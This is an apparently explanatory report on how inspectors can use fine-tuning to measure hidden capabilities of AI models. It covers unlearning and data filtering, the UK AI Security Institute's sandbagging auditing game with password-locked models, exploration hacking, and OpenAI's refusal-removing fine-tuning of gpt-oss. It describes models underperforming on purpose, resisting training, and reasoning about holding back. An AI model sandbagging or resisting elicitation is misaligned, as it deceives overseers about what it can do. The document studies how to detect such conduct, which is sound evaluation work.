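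### Using fine-tuning to predict unseen prompt attacks

These results also matter for models that outsiders can only prompt. An inspector can't try every prompt, so the worst answer found is only a lower limit on how bad the answers can get. Che and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning could give a more cautious estimate. For each model, they compared the better of the adapter and full fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. It also took less computation, with 16 or fewer forward passes by the researchers' count, compared with 5,120 to 25,600 for one of the token searches.

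As a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a useful warning of what an unknown prompt might bring out, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

Predicting which models would be most vulnerable was harder. The results of deleting weights and training on Wikipedia text correlated with the success of the private attack, though less strongly than with that of the five known attacks. The 65 models also all descend from one model of 8 billion weights, and many are successive versions from the same run, so they are far from 65 independent trials. Success on WMDP-Bio predicted little about success on the Institute's own biology test, so an inspector can extrapolate more safely from one attack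 to another than from one subject to another.

### Filtered models resist much longer training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The strongest filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

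The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on two passes through 24,453 specialist documents. A run took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. The models substantially resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining had withstood. Che and colleagues had needed well under a million tokens to restore knowledge to unlearned models.

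Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a simpler test and gives clearer evidence of whether knowledge was hidden or newly taught. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Unrelated text can't teach the missing facts, so recovery points to hidden knowledge. An inspector could run this test without sending the owner any sensitive data.

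Scores can also rise because the model gets better at taking the test, regardless of any hidden or newly taught knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868, and built a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. They also found that scores often rose when they trained models on deliberately false biology documents, probably because the models had learned to exploit patterns in the questions.

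Filtering also has a weakness that fine-tuning alone does not reveal. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when a passage in the prompt supplied it, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. A model that lacks the facts can therefore still help someone who finds them with a search engine.

### How far unlearning had improved by late 2026

Unlearning fails so easily because it mostly changes what a model outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with an idealised case. They trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never seen the material. The two then behaved alike, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back in the imitator. A model trained from random weights on an unlearned model's outputs did not acquire the hidden knowledge. A version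 that needs less compute starts from a copy of the unlearned model, mixes random noise into the copy's weights, and trains it to behave like the unlearned model.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the pretraining data instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as an RMU model to match an unfiltered one. The RMU model's loss fell steeply almost at once during fine-tuning, while filtered models' loss declined gradually.

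Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that raised the loss on a sample of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results at about 1 billion weights:

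| Treatment | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The last model needed 20 times as much training as the model with filtering alone, and this ratio grew with model size, from three at 113 million weights. Both amounts of training are tiny, however. At the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, 2.09 million tokens would take about 64 steps, and 0.10 million would take three.

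In one study, fine-tuning on three steps' worth of text undid the effect of filtering, while in another the effect lasted for thousands of steps. The results probably differ mostly because the researchers measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and phrasing, long before it knows enough medicine to pass an exam. The models, subjects and filters also differed. An inspector therefore can't use the number of steps from one study as a threshold for another model.

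### Why the speed of recovery can mislead

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Two models can give identical answers and still learn at very different speeds, because different weights can compute the same function.

Suppose part of a model depends only on the product of two weights, q = 2 and k = 3. Multiplying q by 8 and dividing k by 8 gives 16 and 0.375, with the same product of 6. But when training pushes the product up, each weight moves in proportion to the other. With a step size of 0.01, the original pair becomes 2.03 and 3.02, with a product of 6.13. The rescaled pair becomes about 16.00 and 0.535, with a product of 8.56, so the same training step increases its product almost 20 times as much.

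The attention heads of a transformer allow this kind of rescaling. Rosati and colleagues applied it to the unfiltered model and a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, then fine-tuned each for 293 steps. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Model | Scaling factor | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 |
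| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn almost as fast as the unfiltered one, and slowed the unfiltered one enough to make it look filtered. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no protective effect after accounting for rescaling. This goes further than their evidence, because they used plain gradient descent and trained for 293 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in the original study. Their main comparison also speeds up only the filtered model and leaves the unfiltered one at its original scale, whereas a fair comparison would use the fastest scaling for each.

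The objection is serious for inspections, though, because an owner could rescale a model before the test so that it learns slowly but gives the same answers. The inspector would see a flat learning curve and might conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. The inspector could reduce this risk by trying several learning rates and asking for several scalings of the model.

Fast learning doesn't prove prior knowledge either. Rosati and colleagues give a minimal example in which the input x is 1 or −1, the right answer equals x, and the model outputs a·x. When a = 0, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. The squared loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 sets a to 1 and makes the model right on every input. One example is enough because the same rule gives the answer for all the others.

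### Testing on facts that the training could not teach

To rule out that explanation, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divide the suppressed facts into a training set T and a test set V, chosen so that knowing one set does not help with the other. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. The attacker fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. If its accuracy on V rises well above chance, the facts must have come from the weights, because T did not contain them.

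The method works because unlearning usually hides many facts at once. The developer suppressed T and V together, so training the model to answer questions about T weakens its general tendency to withhold answers, and it starts answering questions about V again too.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They suppressed the facts as plain sentences, then retrained and tested the model with four-option questions, using 628 facts for T and 157 for V. They define the recovery rate as

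recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training).

For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. The measure is somewhat generous because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is 80% of the way from chance to the original score and still most of the knowledge.

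The study also ran the control that such a test needs, using made-up names and birth years that no model could have learned in pretraining. The researchers trained a model on some of these birth years and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing and much too low to explain the recoveries.

In one exception, Deeb and Roger taught the model all the birthdays by fine-tuning before suppressing them, and two of the three methods then kept the recovery rate below 35%, little better than chance. They suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallow and so easier to erase. A developer who demonstrates unlearning on facts taught this way may overstate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

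To make the test harder, they hid some birthdays while the model kept answering about others, so it had to withhold particular facts instead of a whole subject. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after suppression and 83% after retraining. A low score on V still cannot prove the facts are gone. A developer might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that recovering some would not recover the others. Slow learning caused by rescaling could also keep the score low. But slow learning could not make a model name dates it had never seen, so a high score is much stronger evidence than a low one.

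Suitable facts are also hard to find. When Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, only 785 of the 3,260 were left. They doubt the method can work for skills such as programming, because practice on one problem helps with the next.

### Recovery curves for a suppressed model and a control

An inspector can plot accuracy against training steps for the model under inspection and for a control that never learned the material. The best control would be a model of the same size and design, trained on filtered data. The owner of a large model is unlikely to pay for a second pretraining run, so the inspector may have to use a smaller filtered model or ask questions about invented facts, which no model will have learned beforehand.

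Suppose the inspector has a proper twin and trains both models on the same papers. Each model then answers 400 questions on facts in the papers and 400 on independent facts that the papers don't cover. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Steps | Suppressed model, covered facts | Control, covered facts | Suppressed model, independent facts | Control, independent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
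| 0 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| 10 | 52 | 27 | 49 | 25 |
| 100 | 65 | 34 | 60 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 72 | 66 | 58 | 28 |

With 400 questions, two scores could differ by about 7 points by chance alone. Before training, the models look the same. After 10 steps, the suppressed model has gained 26 points on the covered facts and the control has gained 2. The inspector may already conclude that the suppressed model knew much of the material, and its gain of 24 points on independent facts makes the case much stronger.

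After 100 steps, the control has begun to learn from the papers. Its 9-point gain is a rough estimate of how much of the suppressed model's 39-point gain came from teaching. The estimate is rough because the two models may learn at different speeds. The independent facts don't have this problem, and on them the suppressed model is 33 points ahead of the control.

By 10,000 steps, the models score 72% and 66% on the covered facts, a gap within the margin of error. An inspector who measured only then could not tell from these facts whether the suppressed model had known anything at the start. The scores do show how well either model could perform after someone fine-tuned it with that much data and computing time. On independent facts the gap is still 30 points, so even a late measurement would reveal the hidden knowledge.

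If the inspected model had followed the control's curve instead, a flat result after 10 steps would mean little, because the learning rate might be wrong. A flat result after 100 steps, repeated with several learning rates and scalings, would make most known unlearning methods unlikely explanations. After 10,000 steps, a score of 66% on covered facts would not justify accusing the owner of hiding anything. A score near 28% on independent facts would be good evidence that the model had never learned them, unless the owner had found a way to hide each fact separately.

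## The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game: full recovery, unreliable detection

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether an inspector can infer from a large gain after training that a model or its owner was hiding something. It ran a blind contest with researchers from FAR.AI, a research organisation, and an adviser from Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, some of which were designed to underperform, or sandbag, and a blue team had to work out which ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but the blue team still misjudged three of the five models.

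### Five models, two of them sandbaggers

The red team also chose the tests, which were BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), BigCodeBench (completing programs), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), Intercode CTF (78 hacking challenges in which the model uses software tools to find hidden text) and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when the prompt contained a password. An honest model could not score more than five points below the model it was made from. The red team could give any model strange but harmless habits so that the blue team could not win just by spotting signs of fine-tuning.

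The last two columns of the table give the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging, before and after the team had permission to train the models.

| Model | Made from | What the red team did | Sandbagger? | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama-3.3-70B | Made it imitate Llama-3.1-8B on most subjects | Yes | 25% | 96% |
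| Oak | Llama-3.3-70B | Made it fail at hacking tasks and overuse double negatives | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | Made it overuse double negatives and repeat answer options | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Mistral Large | Made it occasionally switch to Greek, Chinese or Arabic | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Llama-3.1-8B | Inserted 300 layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

Both sandbaggers had password locks. Cedar learned to match the weak model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the answers it gave. The red team trained it on school mathematics, conversations and educational web pages but not on any of the five tests, yet it underperformed by eight points or more on four of them. Oak failed mainly by formatting its requests to software tools incorrectly. Its password was a list of tools indented by two spaces. The usual four spaces triggered the failures,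 so an inspector using standard settings would have seen only the weak version.

### What prompts and internal readings found

The blue team had more access than a user of an interface like Tinker's. It had the weights, could rewrite any prompt and could read the models' internal activity. Its three or four members had 160 working hours for the first phase, in which they could not train the models. They could not compare the five models with one another, but they could use Llama-3.1-8B, which they knew to be honest, as a reference. To win, they had to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and each honest model at most 50%. This rule probably pushed their estimates towards the extremes.

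They got only Oak right. They called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed" and rated Yew 95% likely to be sandbagging, although it computes exactly the same thing as their honest reference model. Yew appeared to have 73 billion weights, so they expected more of it and were suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An automated agent read Baobab's science answers and treated the model's 49.9% score as a possible sign of deliberate calibration.

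The blue team relied most on prompting. It tried 16 extra instructions, including fake administrator overrides, psalms and orders to do badly, and expected the sandbaggers to improve the most. But Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference model, and irrelevant text improved some honest models. Maple's score rose from 5% to 48% when the team showed it a won game of tic-tac-toe, which the team took as strong evidence of sandbagging. Prompting did help with Oak, whose score on the hacking test rose by eight points.

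Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did somewhat better. The blue team trained them to recognise when a model was playing a dishonest character. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but double negatives set them off on Baobab, and Oak's readings did not rise even when the blue team told it to sandbag. The blue team therefore gave the probes little weight, even where they were right.

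After the game, the researchers added random noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak. The best score over several noise levels was on average 9% above the starting score on tests where the model sandbagged, and 4% above it on other tests. The gain correlated at 0.74 with how far the model had fallen below its original version, whether or not the researchers had first unlocked it. Adding noise could therefore show that a model was underperforming, but it could not identify the cause.

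### One demonstration restored both sandbaggers

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger Claude model. It used only one at a time, hoping that so little training would help a sandbagger far more than an honest model. For each test, it looked for a question that Claude consistently got right and the model consistently got wrong. It then trained the model on Claude's answer for up to 64 passes, saving several versions and keeping the one that scored best on the test.

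The next table gives the scores in per cent, including some that the researchers obtained after the game.

| Model and test | Before training | With password | After one demonstration | Original Llama-3.3-70B after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75 | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| Cedar, BigCodeBench | 44 | 48 | 53 | 50 |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF | 31 | 58 | 59 | 63 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37 | 45 | 54 | 55 |
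| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 28 | 41 | 64 | 63 |

After training, both models scored higher than they had with their passwords, and within four points of the original model or above it. This is good evidence that the method can measure a model's abilities. But the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much a model was hiding. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking test from training, but only 13 from its password. The red team's training had probably damaged Oak's hacking skill in other ways, and the demonstration repaired that damage too.

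The blue team never saw Oak's gain, because it ran out of time to set up training on tests that involve tools. It had trained Oak on reasoning puzzles and programming, found no improvement at hacking, and lowered its estimate from 93% to 49%.

This mistake matters for an inspector who wants to keep sensitive questions from the owner. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on examples from one subject often unlocks hidden skills in another. The same was true of Cedar, where one science demonstration raised the hacking score by 17 points and the tic-tac-toe score by 41. But Oak hid only one skill, and training it on subjects where it already did its best left that skill hidden. An owner who hides only the dangerous skill could therefore defeat an inspector who trains only on harmless subjects. Training on about 4,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests ended the models'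 refusals but generally lowered their test scores.

### Honest models improved too

One demonstration raised Baobab from 55% to 65% on GPQA Diamond, and the honest reference model from 61% to 71% on BIG-Bench Hard. The largest gains came in tic-tac-toe, where Baobab went from 28% to 98% and Maple from 5% to 59%. These gains were large because the opponent always answers the same moves in the same way, so a model can win by copying the demonstrated game.

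The other gains are harder to explain. A demonstration may show a model the expected format or a more careful way of working. The researchers also chose the saved version that scored highest on the test itself, which inflated the gains, as in the experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues. Two of the researchers, Taylor and Bloom, add in their commentary *auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the red team's training may have improved a model's skill while the strange habits held its score down. Removing the habits would then raise the score of a model that had never sandbagged.

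A more basic problem, they add, is that a password lock is "not structurally different to benign under-elicitation". In both cases the model does better in some circumstances than in others, and training closes the gap. The researchers could have trained the honest models to their full ability before the game, but a real inspector never receives a model in that state. Alternatively, they could have required sandbaggers with an internal representation of themselves as underperforming on purpose. Cedar and Oak had learned to imitate a weak model and may have had no such representation.

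### Measuring a ceiling and proving bad faith

An inspector can use the same training job for two purposes. The first is to measure the model's ceiling, meaning the best it can do after an agreed amount of training. Why the score rose doesn't matter for this purpose. If Baobab reaches 65% after one demonstration, anyone who can train it can get 65%, and the inspector records that figure. The second purpose is to prove that the owner or the model concealed an ability. For this, the inspector must know why the score rose, because any gain by an honest model could lead to a false accusation.

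Suppose an inspector treats a gain of 10 points or more as an alarm. Tic-tac-toe aside, the researchers' results cover 18 combinations of an honest model and a test, counting two unmodified Llama models. Two of the 18 reached the threshold, a false alarm rate F of about 11%. All three combinations in which a model was hiding at least 10 points also reached it, so the detection rate D was 100%, though three cases are very few. If p is the share of tests on which models really are sandbagging, the probability that an alarm is correct is

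P = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

The table applies this to 1,000 tests.

| Share of tests with sandbagging (p) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Probability that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 110 | 8% |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 500 | 56 | 90% |

If sandbagging is rare, most alarms are false even though the method misses nothing. Testing a model on more subjects also raises its chance of a false alarm. An honest model that takes four tests, each with an independent 11% chance of a false alarm, has a 38% chance of at least one. In the researchers' results, two of the five honest models had at least one.

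A threshold of 15 points would have separated the two groups perfectly, but only someone who had already seen the results could have known to choose it. The sample is also too small to show that such a threshold is safe. Even if the actual rate of false alarms were 15%, 18 honest trials would produce none about one time in 20.

Comparison with a control model would help. The researchers found that even prompting became informative when they could compare a model with the version the red team had made it from. Without such a control, an inspector who alleges concealment needs other evidence, such as records of how the owner trained the model.

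The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* recommends that developers look into training on the test task before they measure dangerous capabilities, because removing sandbagging may be more practical than detecting it. It argues that detection still matters, since a sandbagging model may be deceptive in other ways. It also acknowledges that outside testers do not always have the access needed to train a model.

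### When a measured ceiling is a real upper limit

A ceiling is useful to an inspector only if the model can't do better later. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the assumptions behind that condition and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

The earlier experiments with poor demonstrations showed that supervised training needs demonstrations at least as good as the model's own best work. People can partly make up for lower skill with effort, for instance by spending a week on work that an AI agent produces in five minutes. In the game, Claude was stronger than the models under test and the questions had clear right answers, but an inspector of the most capable model available would have no stronger model to use.

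Even an excellent demonstration may show a strategy that doesn't suit the model being trained. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their scores about eight times as often as human experts do. Training an agent to work like the experts could make it worse, and the inspector would then set the ceiling too low. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* raises a related concern about reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models often develop their own styles of reasoning, which training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt. Cedar and Oak, both made from Llama-3.3-70B, were not reasoning models.

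The inspector also needs enough examples for the training to work. A few may remove a simple rule such as "do badly on tests", but selective sandbagging is harder to remove. If a model deliberately fails only 5 of 1,000 training tasks, solving those five would raise its average score by at most half a percentage point, so training only weakly rewards doing so. Redwood also considers future models that learn over weeks of use. That ability might have developed as a side effect of training on shorter tasks, and developers might have no way to train it directly.

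The training tasks must also resemble the test closely enough that a model which sandbags on one will sandbag on the other. Redwood imagines dividing ten dangerous tasks at random, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, that task has an even chance of ending up in the test half, where training might never affect it. Oak's hacking skill stayed hidden in much the same way. But training tasks that are too similar to the test can give the model the answers, as in tic-tac-toe, where the demonstration supplied the winning moves.

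Any such limit also depends on the tools and training methods of the time. Redwood suggests repeating the measurement as they improve, which an inspector could do only if the owner granted access more than once.

### Evidence that models can resist training

A model might also resist training by behaving during it in a way that keeps its hidden abilities from coming out. The 2025 game did not show this. Both sandbagging models recovered their hidden abilities after one demonstration, but the red team had not built them to resist, and the researchers left that possibility for later work.

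In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform selectively. These models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, but maintained their performance on related tasks. The study also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about their situation. They did so more often when they got this information indirectly from their environment.

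A model can therefore be trained to resist reinforcement learning. The evidence that models resist without such training is weaker, because a model that reasons about holding back may not succeed at it. If an inspector has only a scorer and no good demonstrations, a lack of improvement from reinforcement learning could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that its owner has trained it to resist.

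## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss: what a large budget adds

Most of the training jobs described so far were small enough for an outsider to afford. A low score after such a job doesn't show how much further someone with more money, better data and more skill could take the same model. In 2025, before publishing the weights of its reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI investigated this by training the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

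### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

A company that publishes a model's weights can't block users or add safeguards later, as it could if it ran the model only on its own computers, and anyone can train the refusals away. Developers of earlier open-weight models had used how often the model refused unsafe requests to estimate the possible harm. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version, when what matters is how capable an attacker could make it.

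The researchers judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers left that out because gpt-oss was not close to High in that area and they doubted that some extra training would change this.

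OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget of, say, seven figures in dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

### Two kinds of training

In one kind of training, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero and could leave the model's general abilities intact. Developers call the result a helpful-only model.

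The other kind of fine-tuning aimed to raise the model's ability in a single field. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on specialist questions with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 hacking challenges from public competitions, with access to a command line and a browser. OpenAI did both runs with the reinforcement learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models.

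Wallace and colleagues compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). They did not fine-tune the open-weight models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them.

### The scores

The table combines their results with expert scores and other details from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

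| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after training |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Above the experts; the released model scored 0% because it refused |
| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | 80% | Below the experts, about level with o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the open models |
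| Professional hacking challenges | – | Slightly higher than before, but within the margin of error; 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | – | 0% without hints, like every other model |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field even after this training. The company also judged that releasing it would add little to what existing open models could do in biology, and published the weights.

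These scores date from mid-2025 and don't show what current models can do. The sources of the gains are more useful to inspectors than the scores themselves. In biology, most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and giving the model a browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused those challenges and the trained one didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, used tools clumsily or gave up too soon on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such general skills, so further training on hacking changed little. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions, and having the model choose among several possible next moves. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

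Reducing the biology data in pretraining made less difference than the researchers had expected. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, they did about equally well on biology. Halving the data evidently has a much weaker effect than removing it, as O'Brien and colleagues did, which made their models slow to relearn the material.

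A small fine-tuning run that removes refusals and supplies the right tools might therefore bring out most of the capability that a large budget can, at least if the developer has trained the model thoroughly and hidden nothing in it. The evidence is indirect, because Wallace and colleagues set out to find the model's maximum capability, not to compare budgets.

### What an inspector would lack

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. If an hour costs $2, an attacker with $1 million could buy 500,000 hours, almost a quarter of what the training took. The relearning runs on filtered models took about 34 processor-hours each, and some of the runs that unlocked password-locked models took about one. Those models had only about 7 billion weights, but the difference is still very large. The seven-figure budget is the imagined attacker's, and OpenAI may have spent a different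 amount.

When the training runs on the owner's hardware, the inspector needs no processors of its own, only an agreement on how many hours it may use. Other resources are harder to replace:

- **Data.** Some of the biology questions came from OpenAI's own collections, including one that it had built with a specialist company. Wallace and colleagues note that putting such data together probably takes more expertise than a novice has.
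- **Stronger models.** OpenAI used o3 to write some of the training material and a precursor of o3 to demonstrate hacking. No such help exists for the most capable model.
- **Experts for comparison.** OpenAI measured 19 scientists with doctorates on one laboratory test and 12 on another.

A government institute could probably find the experts and might have better data on weapons than the model's owner does. A small private firm would struggle to get either.

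OpenAI asked outsiders to review the experiment rather than repeat it because, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the work needed infrastructure and technical expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. With an interface like Tinker's, the owner would supply the infrastructure, but the inspector would still need people who know how to train a large model well.

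### What the outside reviewers asked for

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes its part in the review. OpenAI showed the reviewers a draft of the study, details of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on o4-mini, and its researchers answered questions for an hour. The reviewers did not train the model themselves, and they could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days.

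METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to train on material closer to the test about published laboratory procedures, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI added such material, but gpt-oss still fell short of the experts. METR also wanted refusal rates from before and after training, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of ability, and graphs of how scores rise with more computation at test time. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the professional hacking challenges to solve 75% of them at least once.

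SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed the method. OpenAI says that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. For instance, it declined to rerun every test with a program that picks the best of several answers, because it expected little gain.

OpenAI only partly settled one of METR's urgent requests, which asked what result would make the company classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account, and it removed one reference to the confidential draft at the company's request.

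OpenAI had an interest in a low score because it wanted to release the model. Anyone who doubts the result can now download gpt-oss and try to train it to a higher score. If the weights had stayed secret, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's account, unless it had let them direct some training themselves.

### Compute-equivalent gain, and why cheap training once added more

Earlier evidence made cheap training look more powerful than it did in the hacking experiments. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools or to choose among several answers. To compare them, they calculated each technique's compute-equivalent gain:

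gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation that would have produced an equally good model without the technique. WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to answer questions with a web browser, had a gain of more than 13 on one benchmark, meaning that its developer would have needed over 13 times as much training computation to reach the same score without the browser. The fine-tuning used about 0.01% of the original training computation. For gpt-oss-120b, 0.01% would be 210 processor-hours, or about $420 at the price assumed above.

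Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and each gain applies only to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later used the same measure for early reasoning models and found a gain of around 10 on three tests of science and mathematics.

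Developers now apply many of these techniques before they release a model. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to reason at length and use a browser, so the attackers could not improve it much by adding those skills again. This probably explains much of the contrast with the 2023 estimates. An inspector should expect large gains from a small job mainly when the owner has held back some ability, or when there is a new technique that the owner has not yet applied.

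### How owners test models that stay secret

OpenAI's policy asks for less extensive testing of models whose weights it does not release than the company carried out on gpt-oss. The Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best available tools. It says the effort should depend on the access misusers are likely to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release.

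OpenAI has made helpful-only versions of several models. It let biology experts use the helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 to work through their own scenarios and judge how much the model would help a novice. It also gave outside testers in biology and cybersecurity some models both with and without safeguards.

A helpful-only version removes one large obstacle to measurement, as the biology results show. But a model can comply with every request and still do badly on purpose, as the password-locked models did. The policy also focuses on misusers. Customers of a closed model can't change its weights, so testing without fine-tuning makes sense if they are the only threat. But the owner could fine-tune the model, and so could someone who stole the weights. A rival state would worry most about the owner, and it could not learn from the framework's tests for closed models what the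 owner could do with more training.

### When a lower bound is enough

One objection to inspector-directed fine-tuning is that a short job can show only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI accepts this limit even for its own tests. Its framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and its model card adds that better tools or methods could substantially raise the hacking scores. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have missed the maximum because they had fairly little training data, used simple tools and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. An inspector with a few hundred examples can hardly claim more than a lower bound, unless the conditions for a true ceiling hold.

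For some decisions, though, a lower bound is all the inspector needs. Let m be the measured score, c the best score that anyone could get from the model, and T a threshold at which the parties have agreed to act. Since m can't exceed c, apart from chance,

if m ≥ T, then c ≥ T.

If m is below T, c may be above or below T. A short job can therefore show that a model has crossed the threshold but can't rule this out.

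A model can score above a threshold by chance, so the inspector needs a result that clears it by some margin. Suppose the parties set the threshold at 54%, the experts' score on the test of published laboratory procedures. That test has 108 questions, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The model would need 69 correct answers, or 64%, for the inspector to be confident that it had passed 54%. The inspector must also rule out leaked answers.

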